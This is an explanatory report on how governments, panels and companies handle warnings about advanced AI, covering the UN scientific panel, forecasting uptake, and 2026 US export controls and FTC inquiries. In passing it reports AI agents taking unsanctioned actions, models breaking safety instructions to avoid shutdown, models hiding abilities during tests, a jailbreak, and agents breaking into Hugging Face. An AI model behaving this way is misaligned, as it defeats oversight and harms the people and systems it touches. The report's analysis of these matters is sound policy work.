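The UK AI Security Institute gives ministers evidence they can't get from a risk register. According to the UK government, it tests advanced models, advises policy officials on the risks, and builds cooperation between countries. It shares some results privately with officials and developers and publishes others as research.

Schwab and colleagues cite 19 unsanctioned actions from ten test runs. These are good evidence that AI agents exceed their instructions, but a weak basis for estimating how often they do so in ordinary use, because ten runs is a small sample and testers may choose tasks that make misbehavior more likely.

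Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Even governments with experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. For governments without experts, international panels may be the best source of advice that does not come from a company.

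### Two international panels

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* was the first full report from one of these international panels. About 100 experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the second edition, published in February 2026. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created its own panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.

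| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 100 experts under one chair | 40 members under two co-chairs |
| Subject | What advanced AI can do and the risks it poses | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Role of governments | Representatives of 30 countries, the UN and the EU advise the chair | The General Assembly set up the panel, but members serve in a personal capacity |
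| Disagreement | The writers describe competing views | Members broadly agree with the text but need not endorse every point |

On both panels, experts rather than governments decide what the text contains. The UN panel's members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, so they should not immediately lose their seats over an unwelcome finding. Neither panel is entirely separate from politics, since the UN panel depends on the General Assembly for its mandate and the other depends on the UK government to publish its work.

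The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world. Its members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and the others, from France to Saint Kitts and Nevis, have one. This should help it avoid the complaint that developing countries made about the early climate panel, which included too few of their scientists. The two AI reports share a chair and draw on much of the same research, so a regulator should not treat them as independent confirmation of each other.

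A panel of 40 people can agree on a sentence more easily than on a probability. Suppose 30 members thought that AI had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other ten thought 20%. All 40 could accept the statement that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but a reader would not learn that their estimates differed by a factor of 40. A forecasting survey would publish the median, 0.5%, and ideally the spread of answers. It is harder for a government to dismiss the panel's statement as the view of one faction, but the statement gives the government less information about how worried to be.

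### What the UN panel reported in July

The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, a few months after its members took office. It wrote that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" if its abilities keep improving faster than methods for managing the risks. The executive summary gives no probability for such outcomes, but it describes two main ways they could happen: people with little skill could use AI for cyberattacks, biological misuse or financial manipulation, or highly autonomous systems could escape human control.

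The United Nations panel has much better evidence about what AI can do than about the harm it will cause. It reports, for example, that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Its evidence on loss of control comes partly from laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would outside a laboratory.

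Much of the report concerns familiar limits of testing, such as leaked answers, tests that have become too easy, and models that recognize when they are being tested and could hide a dangerous ability. The panel also objects that developers set their own danger thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification. It concludes that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

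The panel suggests harder and more realistic tests, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. It does not tell governments which laws to pass, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

The co-chairs went further than the report in their own statements, which the United Nations (2026) published with it. Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Science can't guarantee the safety of many other technologies either, so this doesn't establish that a catastrophe is likely. Ressa said that the risks, including those "to our species", were too high.

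UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the report to every government on the day of its release. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told them, "Do not wait." Five days later, the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting meant to give all countries a voice.

At the dialogue, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Participants stressed that cooperation should be based on science. This account, from IISD (2026), a think tank that reports on UN meetings, mentions no commitment by any government to change a policy because of the report, though five days would have been very little time for that. The dialogue drew more attention to the panel's warning, but it is not evidence that governments acted on it. The panel's first full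 report, due in 2027, will give governments longer to prepare a response.

### How far the climate comparison goes

People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science since 1988. Both draw scientists from around the world and review research for governments without prescribing policy, but they agree on their text in different ways. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

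Line-by-line approval is slow, and a government can push for softer wording. But governments find it difficult to disown a summary their own delegates approved. The UN's AI panel had full control over its text, so it could write faster and more frankly. However, no government has accepted its conclusions, so a minister who dislikes them can call them the opinion of 40 individuals.

AI also changes faster than the climate. A full IPCC assessment takes roughly six years. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel reports, it would double 10 to 18 times in that period. A report on the IPCC's schedule would be badly out of date before governments approved it. The UN panel plans to update its findings during the year and publish short briefs on new developments, which suits AI better.

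Climate scientists can also test their models against long public temperature records. In AI, private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and hold much of the evidence about them. The AI panel also has to consider whether a model behaves well because it is being tested, a problem the IPCC does not face with the atmosphere.

The IPCC is a good model for building trust across countries but a poor one for gathering evidence about AI. Even a panel that respected would struggle to assess the risk of losing control of AI if companies did not let it see their internal models.

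### Acting on weak evidence or waiting too long

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma." Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. If they act early, they may spend money or block useful products to prevent something that would never have happened.

A simplified calculation helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose a government can take a precaution now, or wait and take it only if clear evidence appears. For an unlikely danger, acting now is worthwhile if, roughly:

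*p × (1 − q) × D > C*

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, q is the chance that clear evidence of a real danger would arrive in time, D is the damage that the precaution would prevent, and C is its cost. For example, a precaution might cost $1 billion and prevent $500 billion in damage from a danger that has a 2% chance of being real. If evidence has a 95% chance of arriving in time, acting now saves an expected 0.02 × 0.05 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the government should wait. If evidence has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, acting now saves an expected $5 billion, well worth the cost.

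Debates about AI usually focus on p, but here q changed the government's decision. Willis and colleagues may be right that nobody can estimate p for AI with confidence. The UN panel's findings about testing still bear on q. If models can hide abilities during tests and companies decide what officials see, clear evidence is less likely to arrive in time, which strengthens the case for acting early.

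The calculation does not justify every precaution. A government could use the same argument for hundreds of speculative dangers, and the costs would add up. Some precautions, such as a long pause in AI development, would also delay benefits like new medicines. Cheap measures that improve the evidence, such as hiring people who can test models, are easier to defend because they are useful even if the danger turns out to be small. Willis and colleagues recommend strategies that hold up under many possible futures and that governments can adjust as they learn more. They would have governments wait for adequate evidence before developing detailed plans. If that evidence comes late for AI, governments that follow this advice may not have detailed plans when they need them.

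### Present misuse or future catastrophe

Another objection to acting early is that it takes attention from people AI is already harming. Willis and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who argues that focusing on hypothetical existential harms diverts money and lawmakers' attention from real ones. This concern is serious if people can worry about only so much at once, as Weber suggests.

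The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, puts present harms first. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing. Two of the report's three leaders work at Chinese institutions, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors include staff from AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which may have an interest in how governments rank the risks. Others came from universities, standards bodies and safety organizations.

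The report sorts risks into five groups. It treats misuse and crime, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing because they have already caused considerable harm. Effects on jobs, education and society are building up more slowly. The report ranks catastrophic and existential risks last. It describes them as "insufficiently understood", especially the conditions that could trigger them, and calls for "forward-looking assessment". It excludes military uses of AI, so the ranking omits one possible cause of catastrophe.

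The World Internet Conference report recommends strict precautions where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, even if the risks are not yet well understood. It calls for developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the means to shut a system down. The UN panel's concerns would imply similar measures, so the two reports differ more in which dangers they emphasize than in what they would have developers do.

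One assessment rated how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to August 31, 2026, and 22 indicators in six areas. Most countries did relatively well at setting up institutions, such as an office responsible for AI, but worse at testing models, checking compliance and holding anyone accountable.

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries sampled, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of controls on how companies deploy AI systems. The paper warns against using the results as a ranking or applying them to other countries. Public information also would not reveal a confidential reporting channel.

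The gap in incident reporting is a particular problem for a government that wants to deal with present harms first and wait for better evidence about catastrophe, because both depend on hearing about what goes wrong.

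## Why do decision-makers act on some warnings and ignore others?

Officials can have accurate forecasts and still make almost no use of them, as US intelligence agencies did for ten years with a forecasting system they had built. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) asked people who knew the system what had gone wrong.

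### A prediction market that analysts rarely cited

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran on the agencies' classified network from 2010 to 2020. Participants traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the traders as a group think the event has about a 60% chance. This market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

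About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market, and in a later comparison these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one interviewee estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports, or one or two a year. The agencies also funded a forecasting competition that produced the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include the competition's forecasts in a finished report.

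No agency took on the market permanently. IARPA, which helped launch it, develops new methods but doesn't run finished systems. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a while, then handed it back. The funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 and matched their answers to five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Share of interviewees | What they described |
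|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 56% | The numbers did not help officials choose what to do |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials did not know how good the forecasts were |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new system |
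| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

Some analysts may have had good career reasons to avoid the market. A numerical forecast leaves a record of who was wrong, and the market gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," and blamed the lack of a responsible office.

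Another interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, because a different probability changes a decision only if it crosses the point where another option becomes better. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 1%. Then both the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% justify it, and a minister can ignore their disagreement. If it is worth adopting only above 5%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

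The percentages in the table stand for 15, 14, 12, two and two people, so the differences among the top three could easily be due to chance. Samotin and colleagues found most interviewees through their links to forecasting projects or academic research, so the interviewees may not be typical of intelligence staff. The main question was how to make such programs last, not why the agencies had ignored the forecasts, and the researchers counted an answer toward every explanation it seemed related to. The interviewees could also be wrong about the causes. Even so, the market's history is good evidence that accurate forecasts can go unused.

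Many interviewees thought the solution was a senior "champion", an official important enough that analysts would start citing the forecasts if he or she asked for them. Sixty percent also favored requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. AI companies' safety frameworks similarly require someone to consider test results before a release, and at OpenAI such results stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Apart from this example, applying the intelligence study's lessons to AI means extrapolating from geopolitics.

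Companies have this problem too. According to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, internal prediction markets at Google and many other companies have a mixed record.

### Better forecasts or better questions

Some forecasters think officials will use forecasts once they see how accurate they are. The best-known evidence for that accuracy is a claim that top amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, traced the claim to an unpublished study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than it used for the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' advantage was 10% and not statistically significant. Yagudin co-leads a forecasting group, so he had little reason to play down that advantage.

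They also describe a case in which intelligence agencies did better than public forecasters. US intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, but Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022, days before the invasion. An official who doubted the forecasters therefore had some reason to. This doesn't contradict the finding that the agencies' own prediction market beat their traditional reports, because that finding did not compare the agencies with outside forecasters.

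Forecasters of distant AI dangers can't rely on a proven record, because nobody can score their forecasts for 2100 in time to inform decisions. They would have to find another way to persuade decision-makers to use their forecasts.

Another view is that officials have to want an answer before a forecast can help them. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former UK Treasury adviser, writes that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. If an adviser puts a percentage in a minister's briefing, senior staff will probably send it back as too technical. The director has asked dozens of officials about large forecasting reports, and most said they had no time to read them.

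The British government tried its own forecasting tournament. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Swift Centre's director reports that the UK has since closed its internal forecasting market.

The director still thinks probabilities are useful in meetings. Two officials may both call an event "likely" and think they agree, then discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. The discussion that follows may improve the decision even if the final advice includes no numbers.

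In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, the superforecaster Michael Story calls the emphasis on politics, uninterested leaders and ignorance self-serving for forecasters. He often meets leaders who are eager to set up a tournament, but he usually advises against it. A fair contest needs precise questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, but the leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. Story also works with the Swift Centre, so his account and the director's are not independent, and both favor the kind of advice the center offers.

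A Czech project partly tested this view. Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, developed almost all of its 54 forecasting questions with 16 public institutions and ministry departments. An average of 72 forecasters worked on them between October 2022 and March 2023, and each institution received its results. A handful acted on them. Slovakia's finance ministry, for example, had asked how likely extreme economic outcomes were so that it could check its own judgment. Other institutions said they had used the forecasts, but the think tank saw no evidence of it. It estimates that only about a quarter of promising contacts will complete such a process.

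Officials sometimes don't use forecasts even when they helped choose the questions. The most successful forecast by the think tank, Czech Priorities, came earlier, apparently without a request from any ministry. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely circulated estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic that year. Czech Priorities says its forecasters' work led to two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, and the actual number was over 430,000. Several ministries used a study based on these scenarios to plan help with housing, schools and jobs.

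Those officials already had to plan for refugees, and a more accurate estimate could change how much housing they planned for. The case suggests that informing a decision already under way matters more than who thinks of the question, and the think tank gives the same advice. However, this is the think tank's account of its own success, and it doesn't show what the ministries would have planned without the study.

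This is discouraging for anyone warning of a distant danger, because there may be no decision under way for the warning to inform. Waiting for officials to ask isn't a solution either, because, as Story points out, a system that only answers narrow questions can't alert people to a risk they haven't thought of. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* warns that forecasts may have little effect on policymakers who took no part in making them. Inviting officials to help from the start might give them a reason to care about the answer, but the Czech results suggest that many would still drop out.

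### The messenger

Research on war helps explain how decision-makers respond to warnings. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) compares how the United States, the UK, Germany and three international organizations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

The book's concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), disputes the common claim that leaders ignored clear warnings of these conflicts. It argues that earlier researchers counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most reports on the countries concerned were not presented as warnings, or were hedged so heavily that a busy reader could miss the point. After a disaster, a sentence deep in such a report looks like a clear warning. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a book that the CIA's journal reviewed in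 2025, often recommends issuing a warning separately rather than inside a routine report.

Meyer (2020) writes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that warnings tend to work when they come from people who have a good record, know the decision-maker personally, understand what he or she cares about and share the same broad political outlook. These people are also willing to risk their careers. Officials hear many warnings, usually from people who want money for something, so they learn to ask what the messenger stands to gain.

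If political outlook matters that much, leaders will tend to discount correct warnings from their opponents. But these findings come from case studies, so part of the effect may arise because the people a leader trusts also have better information or choose better moments to speak.

AI companies show why a messenger's interests matter. They know their models best, but a company that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's power, and strict rules might hurt its smaller rivals more. The employees who told Axios that unreleased models were unsafe have less to gain, but they spoke anonymously, so officials can't check their records. These cases are consistent with the research on war but don't test it. A direct test would give three groups of officials the same AI risk assessment, attributed to a company for one group, a government institute for another and a university for the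 third.

### Timing and focusing events

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a disaster that makes officials receptive to earlier warnings, as Hurricane Katrina did in California. Thomas Birkland defined the term precisely, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, repeats his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible, to an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

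Birkland uses the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell in advance which events will have an effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the cause. It usually takes several events to change policy, and the opportunity is short because it lasts only while the public and the media are paying attention.

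Legislators may respond to an event without learning how to prevent the next one. DeLeo and colleagues found that Congress passed many laws about COVID-19 in 2020, but most provided money or relaxed existing rules, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. They wrote during the pandemic, so they could not rule out deeper reforms later.

A danger can also prompt preparation without a sudden shock. Human cases of bird flu rose slowly for several years in the 2000s without causing a pandemic, which gave US policymakers time to reconsider how they organized responses to health emergencies and who would be liable for problems with a vaccine. METR's time-horizon chart could in principle have a similar effect, because it tracks a trend, as those case counts did, rather than a single event like an oil spill. However, the chart doesn't measure actual harm, as the counts of sick people did.

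The evidence from AI that timing matters is stronger than the evidence for the other factors. The White House responded to Anthropic's October disclosure the same day, but governments made no reported commitments when they discussed the UN panel's much graver warning in July.

The October disclosure involved little known harm, so severity can't explain why the response was so fast. The disclosure followed several months of reported hacks, which fits the finding that events have more effect as they accumulate. But the comparison with the UN report is loose, because one government can quickly issue a statement that carries no penalties, while the UN panel was addressing every country.

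Focusing events, such as disasters, help people who already have a proposal. The political scientist John Kingdon, who coined the term, argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics come together. A disaster can get the problem recognized and perhaps make the politics favorable, but legislators who have to write a solution from scratch may finish after the public has lost interest. Researchers who want rules for AI agents would therefore do better to draft them before the next serious incident.

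### What the warning asks people to do

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of claim a warning can make: what will happen, why it matters to the recipients, and what they should do. "AI agents are getting better at hacking" makes only the first kind of claim. A hospital director can do much more with a message that adds, "Your patient records run on software they can break into, and there is a fix you can install today."

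Meyer thinks an influential COVID-19 model from Imperial College London persuaded the British government partly because it let officials compare how many people might die under each policy being discussed. But warners may lose credibility if they recommend something leaders consider impossible. Early in the pandemic, British officials considered a lockdown like China's or Italy's inconceivable and did not examine the option in depth. An adviser who had recommended one in January 2020 might have seemed unrealistic, although the government imposed one in March.

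Meyer and Otto (2016) suggest in *How to warn* that organizations that can't give credible advice concentrate on accurate reporting. This suggestion suits a panel of scientists better than a laboratory that tests models, since the laboratory often knows which safeguard failed.

Evidence from AI partly supports the idea that warnings work better when a remedy is available. OpenAI's testers had a remedy, because the company could choose not to release the model. RAND's assessment for the US government gave emergency planners no response specific to AI. Both cases fit the idea, but OpenAI also had much more specific evidence of a problem, so the remedy may not explain the difference.

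Decision-makers also weigh the downsides of acting. One of the most successful warnings that Meyer and his co-authors found drew attention to the downsides of inaction too. It explained how the conflict would affect voters such as evangelical Christians and harm the leader's chances in an election, rather than relying on descriptions of human suffering. Leaders also have to choose between problems, and in a busy week they may pass over a warning for one that is less serious but more urgent.

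The known responses to AI warnings have mostly required little sacrifice compared with the dangers described. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, accepted delays of only weeks. Decision-makers seem to prefer such measures, but these are also quicker to arrange, and the evidence may not yet have justified more. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

### False alarms

In 2009 critics accused the British government of overreacting to swine flu, which turned out much milder than expected. Meyer suggests that the memory of this episode is one reason officials may have underestimated COVID-19 in early 2020. Another may be that they were planning for influenza, while many Asian governments had prepared for more dangerous viruses. Both explanations are plausible, but Meyer doesn't test them.

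Some false alarms are unavoidable even when the warnings are good. Suppose that each warning has a 5% chance of being followed by a disaster, and that a $1 billion precaution would prevent $50 billion in damage from that disaster. Acting on 20 such warnings costs $20 billion and on average prevents one disaster, saving $50 billion, but the other 19 precautions will seem wasted. A minister who stops acting on warnings after five false alarms would be abandoning a good policy, yet there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that the first five warnings will all be false alarms.

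*Warning Against Recurring Risks* models this problem mathematically for an agency like the World Health Organization, which learns of possible disasters before its member states do. Each warning can prompt a response now but may damage the agency's reputation and so weaken the response to later warnings. An agency might therefore keep quiet about moderate dangers so that people will believe its warnings about severe ones.

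People who give warnings can have an incentive to give too many. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that a warning transfers some responsibility to the people who receive it, and that they may suspect the sender of trying to avoid blame. A safety team that expects criticism for missing a danger but not for exaggerating one has good reason to warn about everything, which gives its managers good reason to stop listening.

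Claims about how false alarms affect AI policy rest almost entirely on inference from other fields. AI 2027 may have lost some credibility when its dates changed, but nobody seems to have measured this among officials.

People may also mistake a warning about a small risk for a false alarm when the event doesn't happen. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, so they strongly expected none by then. If none occurs, an official who remembers only that "experts warned of an AI catastrophe" might think they were wrong. Forecasters can make this mistake less likely by stating in the warning that they don't expect a catastrophe by the deadline and explaining why a precaution is worthwhile anyway.

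### When a successful warning looks wrong

If a warning leads to a precaution that prevents the harm, people see the cost of the precaution but no disaster. They would see the same thing if there had never been any danger.

Suppose a tester warns that an AI system has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident within a year, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the tester is right and a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. If the company does nothing and the year passes without an accident, the observer's confidence in the tester should fall to about 44%. If the company instead adds a safeguard that would cut a real 20% risk to 5%, a year without an accident should lower that confidence only to about 49%. Adding the safeguard was sensible, but it also removed most of the evidence about whether the tester was right.

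The Czech refugee forecast was easy to check. Preparing housing for refugees doesn't stop a war from driving them out of their homes, so people could count the arrivals and compare them with the forecast. Forecasts of AI capabilities are similar, because a regulator's preparations usually won't stop a model from reaching a certain score. Warnings of catastrophe are much harder to judge, because they are meant to prevent the event they predict.

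Evaluators can look for evidence besides the final outcome. If a tester warns that a model can switch off its log, engineers can try to reproduce the fault before and after they install a safeguard. They can also compare similar systems with and without the safeguard. If only the unprotected systems keep having near misses, the warning was probably right and the safeguard probably works. Evaluators may learn nothing from these comparisons about dangers that produce no near misses.

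### Records that would show uptake

Marcus Abramovitch argues in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that there is little evidence that forecasting has improved decisions. He compares it with campaigns credited with getting hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. Defenders of forecasting reply that much of its influence on officials and AI companies is not public. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and the Czech project shows that people sometimes claim to have used a forecast when there is no sign that they did.

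Forecasting programs tend to keep good records of accuracy. For example, RAND's crowd forecasting program, now closed, collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. Its public archive includes each forecaster's score and the outcomes of 298 questions, but it is not designed to show which decisions the forecasts changed.

Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends a formal way for policymakers to request forecasts and a review of how those forecasts influenced decisions. A fuller set of records would include:

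| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The exact wording and date of the warning | Whether anyone gave a clear warning before the event |
| Who asked for it, who received it and when | Whether decision-makers noticed it |
| The option they preferred before and after they read it | Whether it changed the decision |
| Their reasons if they rejected it | Whether they disbelieved it, or believed it and thought action too costly |
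| Tests of any precaution they took | Whether the decision reduced the danger |

After a meeting, decision-makers may sincerely misremember what they had planned to do, so someone has to write down their preferred option before they see the forecast. They could also agree in advance on what would change their minds, such as delaying a release if testers put the chance of a serious failure above 2%. Companies already do something like this when they set capability thresholds.

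Such records might make people less candid. Some intelligence analysts apparently avoided the prediction market because it would show when they had been wrong, and a minister has even more reason to fear a file of rejected warnings. But Meyer argues in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that the public should be able to hold leaders accountable if they reject warnings from trustworthy sources. A government could keep the records confidential for several years but let an independent auditor read them sooner. The auditor would need to see the rejected warnings that came to nothing as well as those that proved right, because otherwise every rejection would look like a mistake.

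## How do states differ from companies, nonprofits and international bodies in acting on a warning?

An organization that accepts a warning also needs the power to act on it. An AI company can stop training a model within hours, but its rivals can continue. A government has the power to stop every company in its territory, though it may never learn of the danger.

| Actor | Obtain information | Verify it | Stop an activity | Bind rivals | Pay for precautions | Answers to |
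|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Sees its own models in full and little of others' | Can test its own models, but gains from a good result | Its own, immediately | No | Yes, while investors accept the cost | Shareholders, courts, regulators |
| Nonprofit | Sees what companies show it | Yes, where companies let it in | No | No | Little | Donors |
| Expert panel | Has published research and what companies volunteer | Rarely | No | No | Almost nothing | Whoever appointed it |
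| Intergovernmental body | Asks its members | Only if members accept inspections | Rarely | Only members that consent | From members' contributions | Member governments |
| State | Can compel companies in its territory | Yes, if it employs the right experts | Yes, in its territory | Yes, in its territory | Yes, from taxes | Voters, legislators, courts |
| European Union | Can compel companies that sell there | Yes, if it employs the right experts | Can take a model off its market | Yes, in its market | From a small budget | Member states, its parliament, its courts |

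METR could examine four companies' models only because the companies agreed, and the UN panel can't make a company hand over a log.

An intergovernmental body has only the powers its member states give it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no equivalent for AI, can send inspectors into nuclear sites because states signed agreements that let them in. If inspectors find a violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where states decide what to do.

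The EU has some of the powers of a state and some of the limits of an international body. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model and require it to withdraw the model from the European market. These rules bind companies directly, and a member country that voted against them still has to apply them, which makes the EU much stronger than the UN. But its budget is only about 1% of its members' combined national income. The AI Act also doesn't cover military and national security uses, which the members kept for themselves, so the EU can't act against a member's army as it can against a company that sells an unsafe chatbot.

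### The order that switched off two models

The clearest use of state power in 2026 began on June 2, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order called the framework voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the president could have imposed such a requirement only if an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

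Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied existing export control law, which usually restricts the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

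The warning behind the order is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood it to involve a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could identify the same flaws without a jailbreak.

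An unnamed senior official gave Fox Business a different account, blaming Anthropic's reaction when the government raised its concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently rested on a report from Amazon, with no formal tests and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the official defending the order both had reasons to favor their own accounts, so outsiders can't settle the question without the government's evidence.

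The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on July 1, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain the order while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government may have wanted the commitments all along, in which case the order succeeded in under three weeks.

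It also influenced OpenAI, which had received no order. On June 26, the company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, such requests are voluntary in name only. The think tank often opposes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

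States can act quickly on a warning. The June order took a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in hours, which no nonprofit or panel could have done. Whether this made anyone safer depends on what the security commitments changed.

### Compelled answers and voluntary promises

A state can also compel a company to provide information, whereas a company can decline an interview with METR. In the United States, courts can enforce demands from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues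 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC's legal authority covers "unfair or deceptive" practices. This suits cases where a company advertises a model as safe while its own tests show otherwise, but it suits distant dangers less well. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to injure consumers substantially, so the FTC need not wait for harm, but it would struggle to show that a 1% chance of catastrophe in 2050 meets that test. A company that openly described such a risk might not be deceiving anyone either.

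Yang Chen (2026), citing the New York Post in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the inquiry started before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that it sped up afterwards. An FTC official told the Post that the agency was not asking the companies to stop or change anything at that point.

The inquiry also covers METR, according to Yang. If companies think that a government agency can obtain their confidential material from METR, they may share less with METR. Compulsory disclosure can therefore discourage voluntary disclosure, unless the law protects what companies share with outside assessors.

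The White House has relied on promises for its main safety measures. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On December 3, officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates, which a Reuters report gives in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

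- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for checking that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
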